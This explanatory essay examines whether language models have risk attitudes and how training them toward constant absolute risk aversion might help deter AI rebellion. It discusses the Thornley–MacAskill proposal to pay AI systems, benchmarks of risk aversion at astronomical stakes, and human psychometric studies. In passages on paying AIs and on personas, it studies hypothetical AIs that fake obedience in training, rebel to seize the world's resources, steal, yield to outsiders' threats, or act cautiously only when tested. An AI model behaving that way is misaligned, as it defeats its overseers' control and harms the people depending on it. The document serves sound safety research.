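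Mikaelson and colleagues measured many of the newest models as nearly risk-neutral, so a simple test of stated risk attitudes would have few differences to predict among them. A more informative test would train copies of one model to different values of a, then ask each copy how much it would pay for a 50% chance of $100. The answers should be about $38 for a = 0.01 and $28 for a = 0.02. Copies that had learned only a bold or timid tone would be unlikely to give both amounts.

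## Whether a set risk attitude holds for tiny probabilities and vast payoffs

A model that values a 50% chance of $100 at $38 has the intended attitude to one small gamble. Developers may care more about its attitude to a gamble they can never safely offer in training, in which an AI system could win control of most of the world's resources. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026, Thornley and MacAskill give that gamble as the main reason companies should try to make their systems risk-averse.

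### Paying an AI system not to rebel

Their example is an AI that ends up wanting to make paperclips, although its developers didn't intend it to. If the developers discover this goal, they will modify the AI or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some checks.

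A risk-neutral AI would be extremely expensive to pay off. If it had a 50% chance of seizing everything, it would reject any payment worth less than half of everything. A CARA agent would accept far less, because its utility has an upper limit. Thornley and MacAskill write the CARA function as 1 − exp(−ax), which ranks gambles the same way as −exp(−ax). Utility then rises from 0 for an agent with nothing to almost 1 for one with a vast fortune.

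Suppose an AI with a = 0.01 sees a 50% chance that its rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that humans would pay it as promised. If the rebellion fails or the humans break their promise, it gets nothing. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperating for a payment of x has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). Cooperating is better once x, the present value of all the AI's future pay, reaches about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day.

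With q as the chance of payment and s as the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed

(1/a) × ln(q/(q − s))

If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of being paid and a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, $81 is enough to deter it. If it puts its chance of success at only 10%, $12 is enough. But if it thinks success is at least as likely as payment, no sum is large enough. Even an AI certain of being paid $800 would rebel if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Thornley and MacAskill therefore don't expect payment to restrain extremely powerful systems. They hope that weaker ones would accept payment for revealing their real goals and helping to make later systems safe.

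Too much risk aversion would also be a problem. In another of their examples, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. An agent with a = 0.01 cooperates, but by the same formula an agent with a above about 0.07 tries to steal. The overcautious version of Gemma-4-31B that Dhoot and colleagues trained might well try to steal too.

A developer could miss the target of a = 0.01 by much more on the low side and still be able to pay the AI. An agent with a = 0.000001 would need about $3.94 million to cooperate, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be affordable for a system that does extremely valuable work.

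### Losing the warning

In the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, a reader objected that the proposal could remove "warning shots". A risk-neutral AI might rebel early and fail, which would alert people to the danger. A risk-averse AI would wait until it was almost sure to win, and by then people could do nothing about it.

MacAskill replied that an AI that accepts payment to show it has the wrong goals would provide a warning similar to a failed rebellion, without the damage. A developer could, for example, give the AI $1,000 and see what it buys. A failed rebellion would probably alarm governments and the public more than an odd purchase in a laboratory. But waiting for one is dangerous, because an AI would have little reason to rebel unless it had some real chance of success.

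The reply also assumes that a cautious AI would take the deal. An AI could be so wary of exposing itself that it neither rebelled nor revealed anything, and its developers might then mistake it for a safe one. A CARA agent would not behave this way if the payment were credible, but training could produce general timidity instead of the intended utility function.

### What CARA implies for one chance in a million

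A rebellion with even odds is an unusual case. Many decisions about vast payoffs involve very small probabilities, for which the CARA formula gives extreme answers. The figures in this part are calculations for an agent with a = 0.01, not experimental results.

To a CARA agent, a chance p of a prize is worth at most −(1/a) × ln(1 − p), however large the prize. With a = 0.01 per dollar and p = 0.000001, this limit is a hundredth of a cent. A risk-neutral agent would pay $1,000 for the same one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion, so a stranger with almost no credibility could persuade it to pay by promising a large enough prize. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The CARA agent avoids it because increasing the promised prize beyond about $1,000 adds almost nothing to what the agent would pay.

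Losses have no such limit. To avoid a chance p of losing L, the agent would pay up to

(1/a) × ln(1 − p + p × exp(aL))

For a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000, exp(aL) is exp(20), or about 485 million. Multiplying by p gives 485, adding the remaining probability gives about 486, and the logarithm of 486 is 6.19. Dividing by a, which is 0.01, shows that the agent would pay about $619 to avoid an average loss of a fifth of a cent.

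| Sum at stake, with a chance of one in a million | Average gain or loss | Most the agent would pay for a chance to win it | Most the agent would pay to avoid a chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.01 cents | 0.006 cents | 0.017 cents |
| $1,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.01 cents | $2.18 |
| $2,000 | 0.2 cents | 0.01 cents | $619 |
| $5,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.01 cents | $3,618 |
| $1 million | $1 | 0.01 cents | $998,618 |

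For large losses, the agent would pay everything at stake except about $1,382, which is ln(1,000,000)/0.01. The two payment columns differ so much because the utility function has an upper limit but no lower limit. Each further $100 of losses makes exp(−ax) about 2.7 times as large, so a large enough loss dominates the calculation however small its probability.

Reducing *a* only moves the problem to larger sums. At *a* = 0.000001, all the dollar amounts are 10,000 times as large. The agent would pay at most $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, and about $6.2 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million.

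A CARA agent values a set of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values, so repeating a gamble does not make it more willing to take it. Many other risk-averse agents would refuse one favourable bet but accept a long series of them. To a CARA agent, a million independent one-in-a-million chances of a vast prize are worth $100 in total, even though it would have a 63% chance of winning at least one. Thornley and MacAskill count this as an advantage, because many copies of one AI could not reason that they should all take a risk that each would refuse alone.

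The St. Petersburg game shows the same ceiling in a single gamble. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite and a risk-neutral player would pay any price to play.

The CARA agent would pay $7.00. Capping the prize at $1,024 would cut the average payoff to $11, and capping it at about $1 billion would cut it to $31, but the agent would still pay $7.00 in either case. This makes the game a useful test of a trained model, because a model that bids more under the higher cap is not following CARA with a = 0.01.

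### Whether threats could succeed where promises fail

An adversary might therefore be able to manipulate a CARA agent with threats even if offers of reward didn't work. The danger depends on how much the AI can lose. If it cares only about its own money and can't go into debt, it can lose no more than it has. An AI with $400 would pay only about half a cent to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all.

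Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error. An AI with pay worth $394,000, a thousand times the minimum in their example, would give up about $392,600 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. Higher pay gives the AI more to lose, which makes rebellion less attractive when payment is reliable but also makes the AI very sensitive to small doubts about whether its pay is secure.

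The possible losses are even larger if the AI cares about the state of the world. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. With a = 0.01 per paperclip, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. They acknowledge that such an AI would care enormously about catastrophes, and they consider whether it would take over to prevent them.

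They argue that it would not, because a CARA agent values making a catastrophe slightly less bad almost as much as preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would prevent. An AI with a 50% chance of success could cut this risk to 10% by rebelling. If it cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of being paid, and if paid it can buy 394 blue paperclips.

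Those 394 paperclips divide the weight of the catastrophe by exp(3.94), or 51.4. Cooperating therefore means a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one that counts 1/51.4 as much. Together these are equivalent to a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe, just below the 10% from rebelling. The margin is narrow because $394 is close to the minimum payment. At $800, the equivalent chance would be 9.8%.

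This calculation works only if the AI expects to receive and spend its money even if the catastrophe happens. Whether it will follow an instruction that slightly increases the risk of catastrophe depends on the same condition. If it is 90% confident that it could still spend its pay, it will accept an instruction that makes the catastrophe up to about 10 times as likely. It would need to be 99.99% confident to accept one that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

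Thornley and MacAskill concede that they have not fully solved this problem. They advise against giving a CARA attitude to an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare, since it might refuse very beneficial instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They think CARA better suits an AI that aims to follow instructions within fixed rules. Such an AI would regard a serious breach of those rules as the catastrophe to avoid, so obedience would usually be its safest choice.

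They also consider outsiders who try to hire the AI. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay at all, it stays with its developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. This answer covers promises but not threats. For example, an outsider could threaten to destroy everything the AI values unless the AI helps.

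In discussion of the proposal, Thornley has argued that developers would usually win such a contest. They can watch the AI closely and stop its pay if it helps an outsider, while the AI has to consider that the threat may be a test. They could also offer to compensate the AI for any harm that follows if it reports the threat. However, even a threat that isn't very believable can move a CARA agent, as long as the agent thinks complying makes the harm less likely, and developers may have no way to compensate for a large enough harm.

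A different utility function could limit how much both promises and threats sway the agent, but only by giving up risk aversion at some levels of wealth. A function that is risk-averse at every level of wealth has to fall without limit as losses grow. If the function has a floor, the agent becomes risk-seeking when it faces large losses, like the students who preferred to gamble on a likely loss. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down might then take the desperate gamble that the proposal is meant to prevent.

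### Why training might instil the attitude

Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that developers could train AI systems to approximate CARA. One reason is that trainers can easily check the AI's answers by calculating which of two gambles a CARA agent would choose, whereas it is hard to judge whether an AI has followed instructions throughout millions of lines of code. Trainers don't need to know how much money the AI thinks it has, because a CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth.

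They also describe risk aversion as a broad target. An AI that is meant to follow instructions could learn any of many other goals, such as making paperclips or staples, and pretend to be obedient during training. The payment scheme can work with any of these goals, as long as the AI prefers a modest reward with a higher probability to a vast one with a lower probability.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) may also be quick to learn. Thornley and MacAskill point out that in experiments by Betley, Bao and colleagues, GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from a single pass through 32 examples. They hope an AI could become risk-averse before it understands its training well enough to fake good behaviour. But those examples always rewarded the safer option, so they don't show that a model can learn CARA as quickly.

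Two proposed kinds of training use real payments. In the simpler one, the AI chooses between small gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and can spend what it wins. The other adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The developer sets the payments so that maximising the average score also maximises constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility.

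In a simple version, the AI starts with no money and receives one score, G, between 0 and 1. The developer pays it

−(1/a) × ln(1 − bG)

where b is a number below 1 that controls the size of the payments. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.9, a score of 0.5 earns about $60, a score of 1 earns about $230 and a score of 0 earns nothing. A strategy that always scores 0.5 has the same average as one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the training favours neither. In terms of money, it treats a sure $60 as equal to a 50% chance of $230, which is exactly how a CARA agent with a = 0.01 values that gamble.

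This method works even when nobody knows what probabilities the AI assigns to its options, as would be true of a rebellion. It can't teach anything about risk if tasks are scored only pass or fail, because the best option for any agent is then the one with the highest chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill suggest using tasks with more than two possible scores, or letting the AI bet on its own success.

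A harder problem is that an AI that ignored the money and cared only about its score would behave the same way throughout training, so the developer could not tell from the scores whether the AI had acquired any attitude to money. To find out, the developer would have to offer the AI gambles over money that did not affect its score.

### Whether the change would be local or global

Because of this uncertainty, people disagree about how broadly the training would change an AI. One supporter of the proposal argued that paying an AI during training would change its motives only locally, because the rest of the training would be ordinary. That would reassure developers who want to keep an AI's other qualities, but it would undermine the safety case, because a habit limited to small gambles in training would not stop the AI from rebelling.

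Thornley replied that the AI could keep most of its other motives, such as wanting to present its answers clearly. But its risk aversion has to apply in situations very unlike those in training, or it won't work as a failsafe.

Critics have the opposite worry, that caution will spread too far. An AI that runs a large company or does safety research has to take some risks, and one that works only for pay might do only as well as its developers can measure. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI needs to be risk-averse only about its own resources. They compare it to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking more risk with the fund's money. They suggest paying for hard-to-judge work later, once people can evaluate it.

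They also recommend testing for unexpected changes in character. A model that learns to make cautious choices might adopt the persona of someone who typically makes them, such as an easily satisfied person or a timid one. Dhoot and colleagues tried to prevent timidity by ruling it out in their constitutions, with mixed success.

### From $100 to astronomical sums

Thornley and other researchers have also begun to test whether such training carries over to higher stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. Researchers may train a model only on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then test it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger (a factor of 1 followed by 98 zeros).

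Dollar sums this large have no literal meaning, and models tended to point out that they exceed the world economy. The prompts therefore instruct the model to treat them as stand-ins for resources, so that 10^70 dollars represents 10^60 times what $10 billion buys today. In each question, a "Cooperate" option offers a better chance of a smaller gain, and a "Rebel" option has the higher average payoff.

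The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025. The table shows how often it cooperated at astronomical stakes, according to the July 2026 paper and the conference abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

| Method | July paper | Conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 2.45% |
| SFT | About 70% | 65% |
| Tie training | About 70% | 67% |
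| DPO | 52% | 46% |
| Steering vector | 39% | No figure; poor results on Qwen and Gemma, better on Llama |

In both versions, training on small gambles has a large effect at enormous stakes, and SFT does better than DPO. The versions are harder to reconcile on steering, because a rise from 2% to 39% is substantial, but the conference abstract calls the results mixed and says steering performed poorly on Qwen. Steering is therefore the least dependable of these results. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects of training in smaller and larger Qwen3 models, in Gemma-3-12B and in Llama-3.1-8B.

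A cooperate rate of 70% is far too low for a failsafe, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model had a 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity, independent of the others, it would have an 83% chance of rebelling at least once in five opportunities. The model's errors may instead be concentrated in certain kinds of question, which would make them easier to study but also easier to exploit.

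The researchers had more success with a reward model, which scores answers written by other models. Their reward model scored reasoning with the right degree of risk aversion higher than risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so this doesn't show that the reward model would make the right choices itself. But developers could use its scores to train another model.

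Always preferring the more probable gain could also produce a high cooperate rate, just as a simple rule could on Dhoot and colleagues' menus. The range of 98 orders of magnitude is less demanding than it sounds, because the CARA agent's decision hardly changes once the prizes exceed about $1,000.

Changing the form of the question may be a harder test than changing the stakes. The budget questions were the harder test for the Qwen models that Dhoot and colleagues trained with SFT. A real opportunity to seize power would differ from a menu even more than the budget questions do, because nobody would list the options or state the probabilities.

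The theft example suggests a way to detect whether a model simply prefers the more probable gain. A model that follows CARA with a = 0.01 should choose a 51% chance of $394 over both a 50% chance of everything and a 99% chance of $10, whereas a model that simply prefers the more probable gain would choose the 99% chance of $10. Developers could then ask the model how much it would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000. A model that offered a few cents instead of $619 would have failed to learn CARA, but threats of unlikely, large losses would have less effect on it.

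## What the ease of shifting shows about whether models have risk attitudes

A developer who trains a model to be risk-averse may be replacing an attitude it already has, or creating one where there was none. Prompts and steering vectors shift models' choices so easily that a sceptic might conclude there was none. The sceptic's argument has three steps:

1. A risk attitude is a disposition, so an agent that has one will choose the same way between the same gambles however someone presents them.
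2. One sentence in the prompt, or one vector added to the residual stream, can reverse a model's choices between the same gambles.
3. Therefore, the model has no risk attitude.

The first step is a reasonable definition, and the experiments support the second. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a prompt or a vector usually does more than present the gambles differently. Sugar coated in wax is still soluble even though it won't dissolve in tea, and a model could likewise still have a risk attitude when a prompt or a vector changes its choices.

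### What each kind of change can show

Reversing the order of the options is a fair test of the first step, because the order doesn't matter to an agent with a risk attitude. The open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested failed mainly when two portfolios were nearly tied, so they could still have a rough risk attitude, though not a precise one. Three of the four 2026 models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested had exactly the same certainty equivalent in both orders.

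An instruction to choose as a start-up founder would choose is different, because it changes the question. An actor who plays a gambler every night can still be careful with money, and so can a stockbroker who buys risky shares for a bold client. When aggressive prompts sharply raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the financial planners' questionnaire, the model was following instructions, and a model with a firm attitude to risk of its own could have done the same.

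The comparison with an actor has a weakness. Actors make choices with their own money when they aren't performing, but a model makes every choice in response to some text. Its default risk attitude is the closest thing it has to an attitude outside a role, and that default may be just another role.

Following instructions also can't explain every effect of a persona. Jia and colleagues' random personas included no instruction to be bold, but they made GPT-4 Turbo much bolder. Perhaps the model portrayed ordinary people as bolder than the assistant it usually plays. But if any long description would have changed its choices, regardless of content, that would be stronger evidence against a stable attitude than the shifts that prompts explicitly request, even though those shifts are much larger.

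Steering is more like drugging someone. A careful person may bet heavily after several drinks. This shows that their caution depends on a sober brain, but it doesn't show that they were never cautious. Every attitude has a physical basis, so some intervention can always change it.

Some strings of gibberish make a model comply with harmful requests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly compares using them to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk.

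The details of a steering experiment can still be informative. If random vectors shifted the choices as much as the chosen vector did, the attitude would be fragile. If only one direction shifted them, and it did so by changing how the model traded safety against payoff, the model would probably be computing something like a risk attitude. If the vector only changed which answer letter the model favored, the experiment would not support either conclusion.

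The sceptical argument therefore fails for most prompts and vectors, and is somewhat persuasive only for irrelevant changes. But this does not prove that models have risk attitudes. At least three accounts fit much of the evidence.

### Models as players of characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a language model is like an author who can write many characters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by people, fictional characters and AI systems, which requires it to model what they believe and want. Later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant and which users mostly interact with. On this account, the default risk attitude belongs to the Assistant, and a persona prompt brings in another character with a different attitude.

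*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction already exists before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When told to act as a judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B introduced itself as an AI that emulates a judge. When it was also steered away from the Assistant, it took on the role more completely and spoke in a mystical, theatrical voice. An ordinary persona prompt may therefore leave the Assistant playing a role, while steering can remove the Assistant.

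Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the characters explain. They describe a range of possibilities:

- The network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals of its own. The Assistant's attitude to risk is then the only one to find.
- A simple mechanism selects which character responds. A model could then be cautious about pensions and bold about start-ups because different characters answer, even if each of them is consistent.
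- Something with its own goals plays the Assistant. If it always plays the part faithfully, tests of the Assistant are enough to predict the model's choices. If it doesn't, a model could be cautious in every test and bold when the stakes are real.

In one relevant experiment, they wrote a user's message telling the model it would get a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the version without assistant training usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

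The missing word was in the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a trained model only predicts text. But they think a looser version could explain the result if the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

The result also means that researchers who measure risk attitudes could mistake optimism for a taste for risk, because a model that overestimates the probability of good outcomes will gamble more even if it has no such taste. This is less of a problem when the prompt states the odds than in tasks such as poker or foraging, where the model has to estimate them.

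Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. A long series of safe choices could come from a timid person or a careful investor. The prompt also affects what an example implies. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it then shows only obedience. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants lasting caution should be wary of training on safe choices that the prompt requested, because the model might learn to be cautious only when asked.

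### Whether playing a role changes what the model represents

If a persona changes only what a model writes, the model is comparable to an actor. If the persona also changes the model's internal representations, it may be closer to a new attitude. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated which of these happens with factual beliefs.

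They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen3-8B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they collected statements that are false but that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". They then used three measures:

- A truth probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They scaled it so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.
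- A challenge. The model asserted a false statement, the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and they recorded whether the model defended it.
- A question that did not repeat the statement but whose answer depended on it.

A prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but barely changed how the model represented the truth of the character's false beliefs. The table shows the results of three kinds of training. The last row concerns a model that became broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Its false statements were about other topics and included denials of historical atrocities.

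| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in truth score | Defended the false statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers, the model spoke as Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often without leaving the role. But it defended statements that were both true and accepted at the time in 65% of cases. Character training had a much stronger effect on behaviour. Its effect on the truth score is less certain. Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere give the same 0.12 as a difference between two kinds of false statement, so it may not be comparable with the 0.05 above it.

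These results suggest that a persona prompt is a shallow change and that character training can be a deeper one, but they don't transfer directly to risk attitudes. A bold investor and a cautious one should agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, if a persona really changed a model's risk attitude, it would change the model's choices but not its representation of the odds.

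Researchers could test this more closely by training a probe on the model's activations to predict which gamble it chooses by default, then applying the probe while the model plays a daredevil. If the probe still predicted the default choice, the model would be computing one preference and expressing another. The researchers would have to check that the probe was not merely detecting which gamble is safer.

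### A default underneath the personas

Another account is that the model has its own risk attitude and that prompts override it. A prompt never changes the weights, so the return of the default when someone deletes the prompt is no evidence for this account. Better evidence would be a trace of the default in every role the model plays. For instance, a model that is cautious by default should play both a daredevil and a miser a little more cautiously than the role calls for.

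The evidence that models are pulled towards their default risk attitudes is mixed. No personality prompt made GPT-4o risk-seeking over gains, which could reflect a pull towards its nearly risk-neutral default. But a constant pull towards the default can't explain two other results. Fan and colleagues found that a "slightly risky" persona made Llama take far more risk than the wording implied, and Okada and colleagues found that a risk-neutral persona made the same model more cautious than it was with no persona.

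It is also unclear whether a steady default is evidence of a risk attitude when it is close to risk neutrality. A spreadsheet that multiplies payoffs by probabilities gives the same answer in any order, and nobody would say that it has an attitude. GPT-5.6 Sol was perfectly risk-neutral at $10 but became mildly risk-averse when millions of dollars were at stake, and that caution is better evidence of an attitude than the neutrality is.

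### Preferences that form when someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic held that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal. Given a choice between bets such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $100, many people choose the likelier prize but then put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. They seem to focus more on the probabilities when choosing and on the dollar amounts when pricing.

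Choosing and pricing may also start different processes in language models. Zhu and colleagues built steering vectors from Gemma's choices and from its prices, and the two kinds of vector were not similar in the early layers. If choosing and pricing drew on one stored attitude, the vectors should have been similar throughout the network. Noise in the vectors could explain part of the difference.

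On this account, the model doesn't store a fixed risk attitude, as the sceptic says, but its choices need not be arbitrary. If a model constructs its preference the same way each time, a developer can predict the result and rely on it. Reasoning models construct their preferences partly by writing out their reasoning, and the leading ones are much steadier than conversational models when the prompt states the odds.

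### How people do by the same standard

Failing a standard that no human meets would be a poor reason to deny that models have risk attitudes. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking, which included questions about their willingness to take risks, questions about activities such as smoking and gambling, and behavioural tasks, mostly for real money. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

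*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The table shows the average correlations in each study. For stability over time, the larger study estimates reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Comparison | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
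|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, over time | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported risky activities, over time | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks, over time | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| One stated measure with another | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| One behavioural task with another | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Stated measures with behavioural tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

People's descriptions of themselves were fairly stable, but their choices in one task did little to predict their choices in another. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor in intelligence tests. People's scores on this factor, measured six months apart, had a correlation of 0.85. The factor explained much of the variation in several self-reports and some in activities such as smoking, but almost none in the behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questions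 about themselves from memories of real life, but construct a new preference for each task.

Pedroni and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at the tasks in the same project. They found that people's risk-taking varied substantially across six methods of measuring it, even after allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers, according to Holzmeister and Stefan's *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (2020). Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory consistently described the same person's choices from one task to the next. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Preference is a Relatively Stable Personality Trait* (2017) adds that people's strategies changed with the task, for instance when it was a game rather than an abstract choice.

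### Measurement error and other replies

Some economists reply that the tasks are noisy and that the attitudes behind them are steadier than the results suggest. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015) estimated that error accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in measures of risk attitude among Caltech students. Two measures of the same attitude would then correlate at only 0.6 to 0.7. When they asked similar questions twice and used each answer to correct for error in the other, they found that several measures of risk aversion were fairly closely related.

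A later study of 4,282 Dutch people, *The convergent and external validity of risk preference elicitation*, also found that correcting for error raised the correlations between methods. It concludes that error explains part of the disagreement.

The size of that part depends on the data. A standard correction divides the correlation between two measures by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. Applied to the averages in the table, it raises the correlation between behavioural tasks only from 0.08 to 0.17 in the Basel and Berlin study, but from 0.20 to 0.80 in the larger one. The correlation between tasks and stated measures stays low in both, at about 0.1 and at most about 0.26. These figures are rough because they apply one correction to averages over very different measures. They suggest that noise might explain why tasks correlate weakly with one another, but not why they correlate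 weakly with what people say about themselves.

Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main cause, because reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures. More reliable measures therefore did not agree much better than less reliable ones, but this result doesn't show how far the average correlation would rise if every measure were free of error.

Holzmeister and Stefan question whether the disagreement between tasks is a fault. They gave 198 students four common tasks and found that the students' risk attitudes matched in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks, about as often as random choices would. But the students also rated how risky each of their choices was, and these ratings followed the estimates from the tasks, so the students apparently knew they were taking more risk in one task than in another.

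Holzmeister and Stefan add that no experiment can test only whether an attitude is stable, because comparing two tasks assumes that both measure the same thing. The same applies to tests on language models.

A single number may also leave out too much. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) points to prudence and temperance, which concern how people respond to a risk when they also face other risks or an uncertain future. Two people with equal risk aversion can differ in prudence and temperance and save different amounts, whereas in a CARA agent *a* determines all three traits.

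The human evidence suggests that the sceptic's first step is too strict. Few people choose consistently across methods, yet most researchers conclude that the tasks are poor measures or that risk attitudes are partly specific to a situation, not that people have none. Models and people are also inconsistent in different ways. The newest models choose very consistently within one kind of gamble, but models' statements about themselves have so far predicted their choices poorly. People's self-reports are steadier than their choices in the tasks and more clearly linked to their everyday behaviour.

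But researchers can't copy the human studies directly. A model whose weights have not changed would easily pass a test that repeats the same question six months later. Correlations across models are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how much the models differ. If every model were almost risk-neutral, the correlation between two tasks could be close to zero even if each model had a perfectly stable attitude. Comparing one model's certainty equivalents across tasks avoids this problem.

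### Tests that would tell the accounts apart

The accounts lead to different expectations in three tests.

| Test | The model only plays characters | The model has a default that prompts override | The model constructs preferences when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order or wording | Small effect within each character | Small effect on the default | Possibly large effect |
| Give a persona new kinds of task | The attitude carries over | It carries over, with a pull towards the default | It carries over mainly to similar tasks |
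| Object to a choice without giving a reason | Persona and default hold equally well | The persona gives way and the default holds | Both may give way |

A persona's effect is most informative when researchers compare it with the effect of irrelevant changes. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, giving the payoff to a human instead of the model changed Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent about as much as reversing the options did and less than changing the layout did. The recipient may still have a real effect if everything else stayed the same. An equal shift in GPT-5.6 Sol would be much more informative, because reversing the options had no effect on that model.

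To test whether an attitude carries over to new tasks, researchers could set a persona with one kind of gamble and then ask the model how much insurance to buy, how to divide a budget, or how many months of savings to keep. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors would probably do badly, since they hardly carried over from one game to another. Success would show that the attitude isn't confined to one task, but not whether it belongs to the model or the persona, because a model that plays a bold character well would be bold in every task. To detect a default attitude beneath the personas, researchers would need to give the model many personas with stated certainty equivalents and check whether its errors all lean in the same direction.

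Objecting to a model's choice tests how firmly it holds a risk attitude better than telling it to be bold does, because an obedient model should follow that instruction whatever its own attitude. After the model turns down a gamble, the researcher could reply that many experts disagree, as Sturgeon and colleagues did. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which characters trained from a constitution withstood hostile prompts better than characters created by system prompts or steering. If the same is true of risk, trained attitudes should withstand objections better than prompted ones.

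Resistance can also come from a rigid rule. Ouyang and colleagues' fully trained Mistral staked nothing on a favourable bet, even when told to love risk. To distinguish such a rule from a risk attitude, researchers should improve the gamble as well as object to the choice. A CARA agent with *a* = 0.01 would keep a sure $40 rather than take a 50% chance of $100, however many experts disagreed. If the chance rose to 60%, the gamble would be worth about $48 to the agent, and it should switch.
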